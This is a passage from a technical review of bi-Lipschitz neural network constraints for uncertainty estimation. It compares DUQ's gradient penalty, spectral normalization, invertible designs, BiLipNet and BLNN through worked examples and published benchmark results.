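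OOD inputs may lie off the training data's manifold. If all the training data lie on the x₁ axis of the plane, a map that discards x₂ preserves every distance between them exactly, but it also maps (1, 1000) and (1, 0) to the same point. Any linear map to fewer dimensions discards at least one direction, and an OOD input may differ from a training example only in that direction.

Nonlinear maps can have the same problem. Suppose the training examples 0, 1 and 2 on a line have the features 0, 2 and 1. The examples stay distinct, but any continuous map with these values gives some input between 0 and 1 the feature 1, which is also the feature of the training example at 2. With a second feature, the map could keep these two inputs distinct. *Nonlinear Dimension Reduction via Outer Bi-Lipschitz Extensions (2018)* proves that a bi-Lipschitz map defined on part of a space can always be extended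 to the whole space if its output is given enough extra dimensions. The general construction uses more dimensions than the input has, so it doesn't help a network that has to reduce them.

For an uncertainty estimate, the distances from new inputs to the training data are enough. A *terminal embedding* preserves the distance between every data point x and every possible input y:

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖.

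The dimension theorem doesn't rule such maps out, because two OOD inputs may still share the same features. *On Outer Bi-Lipschitz Extensions of Linear Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings of Low-Dimensional Submanifolds* (Iwen and Roach, 2022) proves that they exist for smooth, compact manifolds and notes that they must be nonlinear. *On Outer Bi-Lipschitz Extensions of Linear Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings of Subsets* (Chiclana, Iwen and Roach, 2024) extends the result to arbitrary sets of data. For a manifold, the number of features grows with its dimension, its volume and how sharply it bends, but not with the number of pixels. The number also grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so reducing ε from 50% to 10% takes about 25 times as many features.

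Their construction first finds the data point p closest to the input y. It then computes

f(y) = (Φp + g(y), √(‖y − p‖² − ‖g(y)‖²)),

where Φ is a linear map that nearly preserves distances within the data, and g(y) is a correction. Take training examples 0 and 2 on a line, a new input 0.9, and a Φ that leaves numbers unchanged. Without the correction, f(0.9) = (0, 0.9), which is the right distance from (0, 0) but 2.19 from (2, 0), when the true distance is 1.1. Setting g(0.9) = 0.9 moves the point to (0.9, 0), and both distances are correct.

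So a feature extractor with few outputs could in principle measure how far any input is from the training data, whether or not the input lies on the manifold. Noise in the data would do little harm, since Chiclana and colleagues show that the error grows by at most 2(1 + ε)δ if the training images lie within δ of the manifold.

However, the construction is a poor model of a trained network. It searches the data for the closest point in the input space, and the distance to that point is already an uncertainty score. The theory gives no reason to expect that a classifier trained with spectral normalization would approximate this map. In the experiments, terminal embeddings beat linear maps at nearest-neighbour classification of compressed data, but the experiments did not test the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

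The manifold explanation is more plausible if the manifold includes the unfamiliar inputs. CIFAR-10 and SVHN both consist of photographs, so a network that preserved distances among all natural photographs would keep the two datasets apart. It could still confuse random noise, or the output of a broken camera, with a familiar image. Smith proposes using samples of data, possibly unlabelled, to define the manifold, and regularizing networks against collapse on it. The constraint would then depend on which images the samples included.

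## Two-sided gradient penalties as a soft constraint

Van Amersfoort and colleagues published DUQ in 2020, shortly before SNGP appeared. DUQ constrains the network through samples of data rather than by limiting the weights, adding a two-sided gradient penalty to the training loss. The constraint is soft because training can leave the penalty above zero if that improves the fit.

The output comes from DUQ's radial-basis layer. For each class c, the layer multiplies the features by a matrix W_c and compares the result with the centroid e_c:

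K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖²/(2nσ²)),

where n is the number of coordinates of the centroid and σ is a length scale. The penalty adds the values of K_c over all classes to get a single number, s(x), and takes its gradient with respect to the input. This gradient records how fast s changes with each pixel, and its norm is the rate of change in the steepest direction. The term added to the loss is

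λ(‖∇ₓs(x)‖² − 1)².

The target value is 1, and λ sets the penalty's weight. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, still includes DUQ and sets n = 512, σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) prints the penalty formula without the outer square. Taken literally, that version is lowest when the gradient is zero, so minimizing it would encourage collapse.

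### Why the target is 1

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) introduced the penalty in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. A Wasserstein GAN trains an image generator against a critic, a network that scores each image and must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Earlier work enforced this by keeping every weight within a small range, but Gulrajani and colleagues found that this led to overly simple critics and to gradients that vanished or exploded. They replaced the weight limit with the penalty λ(‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)², where D is the critic and λ = 10.

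An upper limit on the gradient norm would be enough for the Lipschitz condition, but Gulrajani and colleagues also penalize small gradients because the best critic has a gradient norm of 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data. For example, if all real images lie at 0 on a line and all generated ones at 2, the best critic separates their scores by 2, the most that a gradient limit of 1 allows, so its slope between them has size 1 throughout. They therefore apply the penalty at random points on straight lines between real and generated images.

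No such reason for a target of 1 applies to a classifier, and in DUQ the target conflicts with a perfect fit. The table shows K for one class and how fast it changes with the distance d = ‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖/√n, for σ = 0.1.

| Distance d | K | Change in K per unit of d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.607 | 6.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.044 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.0002 |

If an image lies exactly on its centroid and far from the others, the gradient is practically zero no matter how the feature extractor behaves, and the penalty is λ. Moving the image to d = 0.01 barely raises the classification loss and can remove the penalty if d changes by about 1 per unit of input. At d = 0.001, d must change by about 10 per unit of input for the gradient to reach its target, while at d = 0.1 a rate of 0.165 is enough. The penalty therefore constrains the product of the features'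 sensitivity and a factor that depends on the image's distance from its centroid, rather than the sensitivity alone.

When a single class dominates the sum, the penalty does rule out one kind of collapse, in which the features are flat in every direction around an image. The factor in the last column is then at most 6.07, so a gradient norm of 1 requires the features to change at a rate of at least 0.165 in some direction.

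### One side or two

A one-sided penalty applies only to gradients above the target. For uncertainty estimation, it is more important to penalize gradients below the target, because otherwise a completely collapsed network would incur no penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues credit the penalty in DUQ with making changes in the input detectable, which requires penalizing small gradients as well.

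The evidence from GANs is mixed. Gulrajani and colleagues trained randomly chosen architectures with both versions and compared the quality of the generated images. The two-sided penalty won 100 times and the one-sided penalty 77 times, which makes 177 comparisons, although they report using 174 architectures. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur roughly one time in ten. They say that the result is not significant and that the one-sided version is probably better in some settings. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) favours the one-sided version, reporting more stable training and less sensitivity to λ. Neither result shows which version is better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a critic needs only the upper bound.

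### One training step

DUQ's training step differs from an ordinary one mainly in needing a derivative of a derivative:

1. Compute the features of a batch of images and their K values for every class.
2. Compute the classification loss, which is a sum of binary cross-entropies, one per class.
3. Run a backward pass from s(x) to the pixels to get the input gradient. Keep a record of this calculation.
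4. Compute the penalty from the gradient norm and add it to the classification loss.
5. Run a second backward pass from the total loss to the weights. For the penalty, this pass goes back through the calculation in step 3.
6. Update the weights, then update each centroid as a moving average of its class's projected features. With the decay of 0.999 in *probly*, a centroid moves only slightly per step.

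Take a model with one weight, s(x) = wx. Its input gradient is w, so with λ = 1 the penalty is (w² − 1)². The second backward pass computes the derivative of this penalty with respect to the weight, 4w(w² − 1). At w = 0.5 the derivative is −1.5, so gradient descent increases w. At w = 1.5 it is 7.5, so w decreases. At w = 0 it is zero, so the penalty does not move the model away from complete collapse.

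This weakness comes from squaring the norm inside the brackets. Suppose the classification loss is aw², which is lowest when the output doesn't depend on the input (w = 0), and let λ = 0.5. For a = 0.75, the total loss is lowest at w = 0.5. For any a of 1 or more, it is lowest at w = 0, so the penalty doesn't prevent collapse. With the unsquared norm of Gulrajani and colleagues, the minimum would be at w = 0.5/(a + 0.5), which is never zero. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues described the penalty in DUQ as the squared distance of the gradient from a fixed value, which fits the unsquared form better, so their experiments may not have had this problem.

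Both forms put only a limited penalty on a network that ignores its input. With λ = 0.5, a gradient of zero adds 0.5 per image to the loss. A gradient norm of 3 adds 2 in the unsquared form and 32 in the squared form, and the penalty keeps growing with the norm. Both forms therefore penalize excessive sensitivity much more heavily than collapse.

The second backward pass also restricts the choice of components. ReLU's slope changes abruptly at zero, so the derivative of the penalty is undefined at some points. Gulrajani and colleagues still trained ReLU networks successfully. They failed with ELU, an activation function that curves smoothly towards a constant for negative inputs but whose slope doesn't change smoothly, until they replaced it with a similar but smoother function.

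Batch normalization causes a different problem. During training it uses the mean and variance of the whole batch, so changing one image also changes the outputs for the others, but the penalty assumes that each output depends on a single input. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore leave batch normalization out of the critic and recommend layer normalization instead. The same objection applies to batch normalization in a Wide ResNet.

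### A gradient norm of 1 can hide a collapsed direction

The map f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient norm of 1 everywhere, so it meets the target exactly, yet it ignores x₂. Written as a map to two features, (x₁, 0), it has singular values of 1 and 0. The lower Lipschitz constant depends on the smallest singular value, which a penalty on the scalar x₁ does not measure.

The only smooth functions with a gradient norm of 1 on the entire plane are x₁ and its rotated or shifted versions, and each of them ignores one direction. DUQ's scalar s(x) can't meet this target everywhere. With ten classes, s(x) is at most 10, but following a gradient of norm 1 uphill for a distance of 11 would raise it by 11. The target can therefore hold only in limited regions, and the gradient has to shrink far from all centroids for K to indicate an unfamiliar input.

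Mukhoti and colleagues call DUQ's regularizer a Jacobian penalty. The Jacobian is the matrix of the features' derivatives, with one row per feature. The penalty limits the length of the gradient of s(x), which is a single weighted sum of these rows. The rows themselves can still be very long, very short or nearly identical.

Suppose a centroid lies at the origin and an image has the features (0.01, 0). A slight change in the second feature barely affects the distance to the centroid, so only the first feature contributes to the gradient. The second feature could change by 1,000 per unit of input, or not at all, without changing the penalty at this image. The scalar penalty therefore guarantees neither the upper nor the lower bi-Lipschitz bound. An image with features (0, 0.01) would constrain the second feature instead, so a varied training set may well constrain many directions in practice,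 but the formula doesn't ensure that it constrains all of them.

Penalizing the full Jacobian J would be stricter, but its Frobenius norm can't show whether J erases a coordinate. The matrices diag(1, 1) and diag(√2, 0) both have Frobenius norm √2, yet the second erases one. A better target is for every singular value to equal 1, which one could approach by drawing a random unit vector v at each step and penalizing the difference between ‖Jᵀv‖ and 1. For diag(√2, 0), v = (0, 1) gives ‖Jᵀv‖ = 0, so the penalty is nonzero. Each draw needs one backward pass to the input, whereas computing all 640 rows of J separately needs 640.

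Even a perfect version of this penalty could not offset the reduction from 3,072 dimensions to 640. It could also harm accuracy, since the features would have to change equally along 640 independent directions, whether or not those directions helped identify the class.

### Local bounds don't prevent distant inputs from meeting

A gradient penalty applies only at the points where training evaluates it. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues therefore leaves much of the input space unexamined.

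A two-sided gradient penalty can be zero even when all the training examples have the same feature. For example, if the training examples are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the function f(x) = sin(2πx)/(2π) has a slope of exactly 1 at each of them, so the penalty is zero, but f is also 0 at each of them.

Checking more points would expose this function, because its slope falls to zero between the examples. It would not expose the next one. Consider the map

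(x, y) → (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y)

on the long, narrow strip where x lies between 0 and 0.01 and y can be any number. In complex notation, this is the map from z to e^z. Around each point it stretches all directions equally, by a factor eˣ between 1 and 1.01. Both singular values of its Jacobian are therefore close to 1 everywhere. Yet the map wraps the strip around a circle, and the points (0, 0) and (0, 2π), which are 6.28 apart, both end up at (1, 0).

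A full-Jacobian penalty would be almost zero at every point of the strip, no matter how many samples it used, even though the lower constant m is zero.

If a map stretches no direction by more than M anywhere on the straight line between two inputs, the image of that line is at most M times as long, so the features are at most M times as far apart as the inputs. A lower limit on stretching keeps the image long, but the image can still curve back to where it started. A stack of contractive residual blocks can't wrap the strip in this way because each branch's Lipschitz constant applies to every pair of inputs, however far apart they are.

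One could penalize pairs directly, for example with (‖f(x) − f(x′)‖/‖x − x′‖ − 1)². If the two ends of the strip's loop were sampled as a pair, this penalty would be 1 instead of nearly 0. It also avoids the second backward pass. However, it covers only the pairs sampled in training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and so about 1.25 billion pairs, while a batch of 128 images contains 8,128. None of these pairs includes an unfamiliar image. The penalty also works against the classifier, which normally brings images of the same class closer together.

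Lassance and colleagues developed a related method to make classifiers more robust. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, explain that the method builds a graph at each layer by connecting the examples with the most similar features. The graph yields one number per class, and the loss penalizes changes in this number between consecutive layers. This encourages the network to preserve similarities, but different sets of distances can produce the same number, so individual pairs of examples can still collapse.

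### Constraining the data or the whole space

Rosca and colleagues compare gradient penalties with spectral normalization on two moons, a dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane. They train a four-layer network without skip connections. Spectral normalization with a Lipschitz limit of 1 severely reduces the network's accuracy, but with a gradient penalty it can still separate the crescents. The penalized network also has much larger spectral norms in its individual layers.

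They then divide the plane into small neighbourhoods and use a grid search to find the largest stretch factor in each. The gradient penalty restricts the network most around the training data, while spectral normalization has a strong effect over the whole plane.

Rosca and colleagues argue that spectral normalization has a disadvantage because it enforces smoothness far from the data, which uses up capacity that the classifier needs. For uncertainty estimation, this smoothness can be an advantage, because unfamiliar inputs come from the regions without training data. A penalty that doesn't apply in those regions uses less of the classifier's capacity, but it also gives less reason to expect that unfamiliar inputs will stay far from the training data in feature space. Their experiment measures only upper limits on stretching, so it doesn't show how well either method prevents collapse outside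 the data.

How well the spectrally normalized network fits the crescents also depends on scale. It fits them much better with a limit of 10 instead of 1, or with rescaled data. The effect of DUQ's gradient target depends on scale too. Multiplying all pixel values by 10 and adjusting the first layer to keep the outputs the same makes the input gradient ten times smaller, so a network that previously met the target would fall far below it.

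The right λ is also hard to predict because it can depend on the learning rate. Rosca and colleagues train two unconstrained MNIST classifiers with different learning rates. The classifiers reach the same test accuracy but differ in smoothness throughout training, so the same penalty weight would be a weak constraint for one and a strong constraint for the other. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also say in their 2021 paper that both the stability of training and the effect of the penalty depend on λ.

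The penalty may not achieve its target. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* that standard methods failed to enforce the Lipschitz constraint in their experiments, while their own method succeeded. They tested critics, so the result may not carry over to classifiers, where the training data differ and the penalty competes with a different loss.

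### Runtime, accuracy and stability

Two later papers trained DUQ with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a standard network and an ensemble of five. The AUROC columns use SVHN as the unfamiliar dataset. Van Amersfoort and colleagues averaged their results over 5 runs, and Mukhoti and colleagues averaged theirs over 25.

| Method | Runtime | Accuracy, van Amersfoort and colleagues | AUROC, same paper | Accuracy, Mukhoti and colleagues | AUROC, same paper |
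|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1× | 96.2% | 0.932 | 95.98% | 0.944 |
| DUQ | 3.5× | 94.9% | 0.940 | 94.6% | 0.937 |
| Ensemble of five | 5× | 96.6% | 0.967 | 96.59% | 0.977 |

In the 2021 comparison, DUQ makes about a third more classification errors than the standard network and takes 3.5 times as long to train. During training, DUQ loses most of the computational savings that motivated single-pass methods, but it keeps them at test time, when it needs only one forward pass and no penalty.

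The benefit is less certain than the drawbacks. DUQ's AUROC is slightly higher than the standard network's in one comparison and slightly lower in the other, and both differences are about as large as the reported errors. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 much more closely than house numbers do. The standard network scored higher than DUQ on both CIFAR-100 (0.894 versus 0.859) and Tiny ImageNet (0.884 versus 0.868).

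We can't tell from these results how much the penalty itself contributes, because DUQ also replaces the output layer and the classification loss. The results come from papers that propose competitors to DUQ, called DUE and DDU, though Joost van Amersfoort is first author on both the DUQ and DUE papers and a co-author on the DDU paper.

Mukhoti and colleagues report that spectral normalization is significantly faster than the penalty and trains more stably. They also say the penalty causes difficulties in networks with residual connections, and refer to Liu and colleagues for the details. The reason may be that a one-dimensional block x + g(x) has a slope of 1 when its branch g contributes nothing, so pushing every block's slope towards 1 would switch the branches off. This explanation fits a stricter Jacobian penalty better than DUQ's, which applies to the final output rather than to each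 block.

The gradient penalty can work with deep residual networks. Gulrajani and colleagues used it to train a GAN whose generator and critic were both 101-layer residual networks. Their critics had no batch normalization, which residual classifiers usually include.

DUQ was harder to train on larger classification tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), which proposes a rival method called NUQ, reports that training DUQ with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet didn't produce a model of reasonable quality. The researchers blamed the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalization, but they still had to start from a pre-trained feature extractor and choose settings carefully to train the whole network.

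With SVHN as the unfamiliar dataset, the resulting version of DUQ scored 88.7 ± 6.3, against 89.6 ± 1.6 for DDU. The averages are close, but DUQ's results vary about four times as much. This version no longer had a gradient penalty, so the penalty can't be the only source of DUQ's instability. According to the paper, the length scale, the centroid momentum and the learning rate all have to be in balance.

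## Architectures with certified two-sided bounds

A gradient penalty encourages a network to preserve distances but doesn't guarantee that it will. Some architectures guarantee the lower bound m and the upper bound M for every setting of the weights. By the dimension theorem, such a network must output at least as many numbers as it receives, so an image network first needs a replacement for downsampling.

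### Moving pixels into channels

*Conditional Invertible Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (2021) describes downsampling operations that halve both sides of an image and quadruple its channels. The simplest, checkerboard downsampling, only rearranges pixels. Decimation reduces both (1, 5, 1, 5) and (1, 9, 1, 9) to (1, 1), but rearrangement keeps the remaining pixels, (5, 5) or (9, 9), in a second channel. Reordering the values preserves all distances, so m = M = 1. Haar downsampling replaces each 2 × 2 patch with its average and three differences, and it also preserves distances if suitably scaled. *i-RevNet* (2018) uses layers of this kind to lower the resolution without changing the size of the representation.

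Combining rearrangement with contractive residual blocks gives a network that is bi-Lipschitz from end to end, provided that the true norms do not exceed the cap. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still relies on contractive blocks for its guarantee, using linear layers with a coefficient below 1.

The drawback is memory, because a 3 × 3 convolution from c channels to c channels has 9c² weights, so quadrupling c multiplies them by 16. If the Wide ResNet kept the 160 channels of its first group and rearranged pixels twice, it would end with 2,560 channels instead of 640, and each convolution there would have 59 million weights instead of 3.7 million. *Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training* (2019) calls this growth a new memory bottleneck and alternates between rearranging pixels into channels and rearranging them into the batch,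 which treats the four parts of an image as four smaller images. Another drawback is that the image's sides must be exactly divisible by the downsampling factor, whereas an ordinary network can pad or crop (*iUNets*, 2020).

### Inverses that fail numerically

Invertible networks can save memory during training by recomputing each layer's input from its output instead of storing it. This works only if the computed inverse is accurate.

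Many invertible networks use coupling layers, which split the input into two halves and change only one. A layer might send (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ + t(x₁)). Subtracting t(x₁) undoes this for any function t, so t needs no Lipschitz bound. Suppose t multiplies by 10 and the halves swap roles at every layer. Two layers then stretch one direction by about 102 and shrink another by the same factor. After eight layers, the factor is about 10⁸. An input of length 1 can then produce an output of length 10⁸, which 32-bit floating point stores with an error of up to 4. The inverse can magnify that error by about 10⁸.

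Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, show that commonly used architectures fail in this way. They report wrong gradients in memory-saving training and generative models that cannot produce samples. In some cases, the formula these models use to compute probabilities also becomes invalid, on both in-distribution and OOD data. Behrmann et al. propose a regularizer for tasks that need an accurate inverse only near the data, and more stable building blocks for tasks that need one everywhere.

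Exploding inverses also matter for uncertainty estimates, even though computing these estimates doesn't require inverting the network. The inverse has Lipschitz constant 1/m, so if it explodes, m is close to zero and some distant inputs have nearly identical features. A certificate is therefore useful only if the m it guarantees is reasonably large.

### The monotone layer in BiLipNet

BiLipNet, from *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024), lets its designer choose m and M before training. Its main component is a layer F that is strongly monotone, which means that

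⟨F(x) − F(x′), x − x′⟩ ≥ m‖x − x′‖²

for every pair of inputs. The left side is the inner product of the output difference and the input difference. The condition requires the output difference to extend at least m‖x − x′‖ in the direction of the input difference. It must therefore be at least that long, which makes m a lower constant. The layer also can't turn a difference very far. The cosine of the angle is at least m/M, so with m = 0.5 and M = 1 the angle is at most 60 degrees.

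The layer has the form F(x) = mx + H(x), where H is monotone, meaning ⟨H(x) − H(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and y, and has a Lipschitz constant of at most M − m. Because the change in H never opposes the change in the input, H can have a much larger Lipschitz constant than a contractive branch. In one dimension, the slopes of a contractive block stay below 2, while a single monotone layer can have slopes from 0.1 to 10.

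Wang and colleagues build H from several hidden layers, each connected directly to the input and the output:

zₖ = σ(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + Uₖx + bₖ), H(x) = Y₁z₁ + … + Y_L z_L + b.

The activation σ must have a slope between 0 and 1, as ReLU does. If W, U and Y collect the weights of all hidden layers, F has the required constants whenever some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries satisfies two conditions:

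1. Y = UᵀΛ.
2. The matrix 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − 2YᵀY/(M − m) has no negative eigenvalue.

The first condition makes each neuron's output weights a positive multiple of its input weights. A neuron that responds to movement in a direction therefore moves the output in that direction. The second condition limits the combined effect of all the neurons. For a single neuron in one dimension, it reduces to UY ≤ M − m, which is exact.

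The proof uses the fact that when a neuron's input changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δz between 0 and Δv, so Δz(Δv − Δz) is never negative. Summing this inequality over all neurons, with weights from Λ, gives both bounds for the whole branch without bounding each layer's norm separately.

The following branch has two hidden neurons:

z₁ = ReLU(1.6x), z₂ = ReLU(1.2z₁ − 1.92x), H(x) = 0.8z₁ − 0.96z₂.

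With both entries of Λ equal to 0.5, the conditions hold for M − m = 2, which certifies that the slope of H lies between 0 and 2. The actual slope is 1.28 for positive x and 1.84 for negative x. With m = 0.5, the certificate guarantees that the slope of F lies between 0.5 and 2.5. Multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output and adding the products would only show that the slope of H lies between −4.97 and 4.97, which gives no lower bound for F.

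### Training without constraints

An ordinary training step would soon violate the two conditions, and checking a large matrix inequality at every step would be slow. BiLipNet therefore trains unconstrained parameters and computes the weights from them. The Cayley transform turns an arbitrary matrix into one with orthonormal columns. In the plane, it turns any number t into a rotation by 2·arctan(t). Exponentials keep the entries of Λ positive. In the two-neuron example, the weights come from an angle with sine 0.6 and the unit vector (0.8, −0.6), but any angle and unit vector would give a valid branch.

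Wang and colleagues prove that their formulas can produce every set of weights that satisfies the conditions, and no others. They adapt the method from *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023), which certifies only an upper bound. The bounds do not depend on how well power iteration has converged. For deep, wide networks, the adapted method needs roughly 1.5 times as many parameters as spectral normalization.

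### Orthogonal layers and preset constants

A strongly monotone layer turns the difference between any two inputs by less than 90 degrees, which rules out many useful maps. BiLipNet therefore places an orthogonal layer before and after each monotone one. An orthogonal layer rotates or reflects its input and adds a constant, so its distortion is 1. With reflections, BiLipNet can represent the map from x to −x, which no stack of residual blocks with contractive branches can do in one dimension.

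One monotone layer between two orthogonal layers can represent every invertible matrix, because the singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. *Structure-Preserving Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Stiff Systems* (2025) mentions a different bi-Lipschitz network whose parameterization uses this decomposition directly. Allowing nonlinear distance-preserving layers would add nothing, because every invertible map that preserves all distances is a linear map plus a constant by the Mazur–Ulam theorem, as Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2025) point out in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*.

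The constants of successive monotone layers still multiply. To get m = 0.04 and M = 16 from two layers, one can give each layer the constants 0.2 and 4. BiLipNet avoids loose products of constants inside a branch, and since one branch can contain many hidden layers, the network needs few monotone layers.

### BiLipNet and SNGP under equal bounds

Wang and colleagues compared their network, BiLipNet, with SNGP by giving both the same certified constants and a Gaussian-process output. On the two-moons dataset, SNGP had three residual blocks with α = c, so m = (1 − c)³ and M = (1 + c)³. BiLipNet had one monotone layer, and each model had about 233,000 parameters. Both started with a fixed map from 2 dimensions to 128, so neither had to reduce the dimension. The out-of-distribution points formed a small cluster away from the crescents.

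With c = 0.1, where the distortion bound is 1.8, SNGP did not completely separate the cluster from the training data, but BiLipNet did. BiLipNet's uncertainty surface at c = 0.1 was similar to SNGP's at c = 0.9, where the bound is 6,859. Raising c made BiLipNet's confident region fit the crescents more closely but hardly changed SNGP's. This suggests that spectral normalization used little of the distortion that the bound allowed. However, the evidence is limited to plots for one toy dataset, without an AUROC.

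For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SNGP had three components of four residual blocks each. Wang and colleagues removed batch normalization and lowered c from SNGP's original 6 to below 1, which made the components certifiably bi-Lipschitz. They then replaced these components with BiLipNets that had the same constants, m = (1 − c)⁴ and M = (1 + c)⁴. The table shows accuracy on clean and artificially corrupted test images, averaged over five runs.

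| Dataset | c | Distortion bound per component | SNGP, clean / corrupted | BiLipNet, clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 2.3 million | 76.7% / 58.7% | 86.2% / 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 494 | 72.5% / 54.7% | 86.7% / 72.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 18.6 | 62.7% / 52.3% | 84.5% / 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 2.3 million | 36.9% / 25.5% | 51.0% / 35.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 494 | 33.0% / 24.3% | 55.2% / 39.2% |
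| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 18.6 | 26.5% / 19.3% | 54.4% / 41.1% |

BiLipNet with the strictest bound beats SNGP with the loosest one on both datasets. The bound for all three components together is about 6,400 (18.6³), much weaker than it appears from the table, and the certificate doesn't cover layers outside the components.

The results are mixed for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, BiLipNet's expected calibration error was 0.010 to 0.020, compared with 0.057 to 0.069 for SNGP. On CIFAR-100, BiLipNet's error was nearly double SNGP's, at 0.194 to 0.230 compared with 0.101 to 0.131, though Wang and colleagues describe it as slightly higher.

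SNGP's low accuracy may not be due to the bounds alone. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks* (2020), the invertible residual networks of Behrmann and colleagues, which also have contractive branches, were about as accurate as ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues used a narrower SNGP so that both models would fit on one graphics card, and a network designed for batch normalization may train badly without it.

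Restoring batch normalization removed SNGP's certificate but brought its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images to 72.3% at c = 0.95, 17 points above the best BiLipNet. At c = 0.35, BiLipNet was still more accurate on corrupted images, with 41.1% against 37.0% on CIFAR-100 and 72.6% against 70.4% on CIFAR-10.

These image experiments show that BiLipNet classifies better under a given bound, but they did not measure OOD detection, so they don't show whether a certified lower constant improves it.

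### Bounds from convex functions

In *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi obtain both bounds without stacking layers. They extend a 2023 network by Kinoshita and colleagues that has only a lower bound. That network is the gradient of the sum of a convex function and (m/2)‖x‖². In one dimension, the derivative of a convex function never decreases, and the extra term adds m to the slope of that derivative.

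The new network, BLNN, also needs an upper bound. It gets one from the Legendre–Fenchel transform, which turns a function that curves upwards at least at a certain rate into one that curves upwards at most at the inverse of that rate. For an input x, BLNN computes its output as follows:

1. Take a neural network G that is convex in its input. Non-negative weights between its hidden layers and convex, non-decreasing activations ensure this.
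2. Form F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2β), which curves upwards at a rate of at least 1/β.
3. Find the y that maximizes ⟨y, x⟩ − F(y).
4. Output y + mx.

The result has lower constant m and upper constant M = m + β. For example, if G is zero, the maximum is at y = βx, so the output is (m + β)x. If G(y) = |y| in one dimension, y stays at 0 while x is between −1 and 1, and changes at rate β outside that interval. The output has slope m inside the interval and slope M outside it, so one unit reaches both constants exactly.

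Step 3 has no general formula, so BLNN runs an optimization for every input. Stopping early weakens the certificate. By a theorem in the first version of the paper, if each y has an error of at most 0.001, the distances between inputs at least 0.1 apart scale by factors at most 0.02 outside the intended range. The guarantee weakens for closer pairs and disappears as their distance approaches zero. With gradient descent, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi can bound the upper constant after any number of steps, but they found no such bound for the lower constant, which prevents collapse. The lower constant is therefore certified only in the limit of infinitely many steps, although their experiments suggest that it behaves well earlier.

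The optimization also makes BLNN computationally demanding. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi put its computation and memory for one iteration at around ten times those of an ordinary network, even with a shortcut that avoids tracing the gradient through every optimization step. The shortcut requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives. A partial version of BLNN applies the bounds to only some input variables and needs less computation and memory.

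A single BLNN can represent only gradients of convex functions, which excludes every non-identity rotation of the plane and the map x ↦ −x. Stacking BLNNs or adding other layers would relax the restriction, but the constants would again multiply.

### Tightness and detection

To compare the upper bounds, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained several networks on a function that jumps by 1 at x = 0. The best fit has the steepest allowed slope at the jump. With the slope limited to 50, BLNN reached 99.9% of the limit, spectral normalization 32.5% and BiLipNet 6.8%. With a limit of 5, BiLipNet reached 98.0%.

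Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite order for BiLipNet and spectral normalization on a similar step function, with constants of 0.1 and 10. A single neuron in BiLipNet's monotone layer can reach the upper constant exactly, so the low figure for BiLipNet doesn't prove that its certificate is loose. Training may have failed to find the steep solution, which barely lowers the loss when the jump affects few points. In the first version of the paper, which didn't include BiLipNet, all the methods had about the same loss at a given limit.

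Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also replaced DUQ's gradient penalty with BLNN and trained both versions on FashionMNIST. With BLNN, the AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.896 with MNIST as the unfamiliar dataset, and from 0.900 to 0.964 with NotMNIST, a set of letters in different fonts. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.9%. But this BLNN used m = 0 and β = 3, so its certificate gave an upper constant of 3 and no positive lower constant, and the improvement can't be evidence that a certified lower bound helps. They also tried BiLipNet with DUQ but found no competitive settings.

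The lower constant m seemed to matter on the two moons dataset. With β = 4, raising m from 0 to 2 shrank the region in which the model was confident, and the resulting model fitted the data more closely than DUQ did.

### Later designs and what they leave open

Work since 2024 has mostly taken these networks into control and robotics. Zhang, Wang and Manchester extend BiLipNet to systems that turn one sequence into another, where the inverse must recover the inputs from noisy outputs. They show that if a disturbance is added to the input, the error in the recovered input is at most M/m times as large as the disturbance, plus a term for uncertainty about the system's starting state. Their layers satisfy a single inequality that implies both bounds. If Δu is the difference between two inputs and Δy the difference between the outputs, it requires

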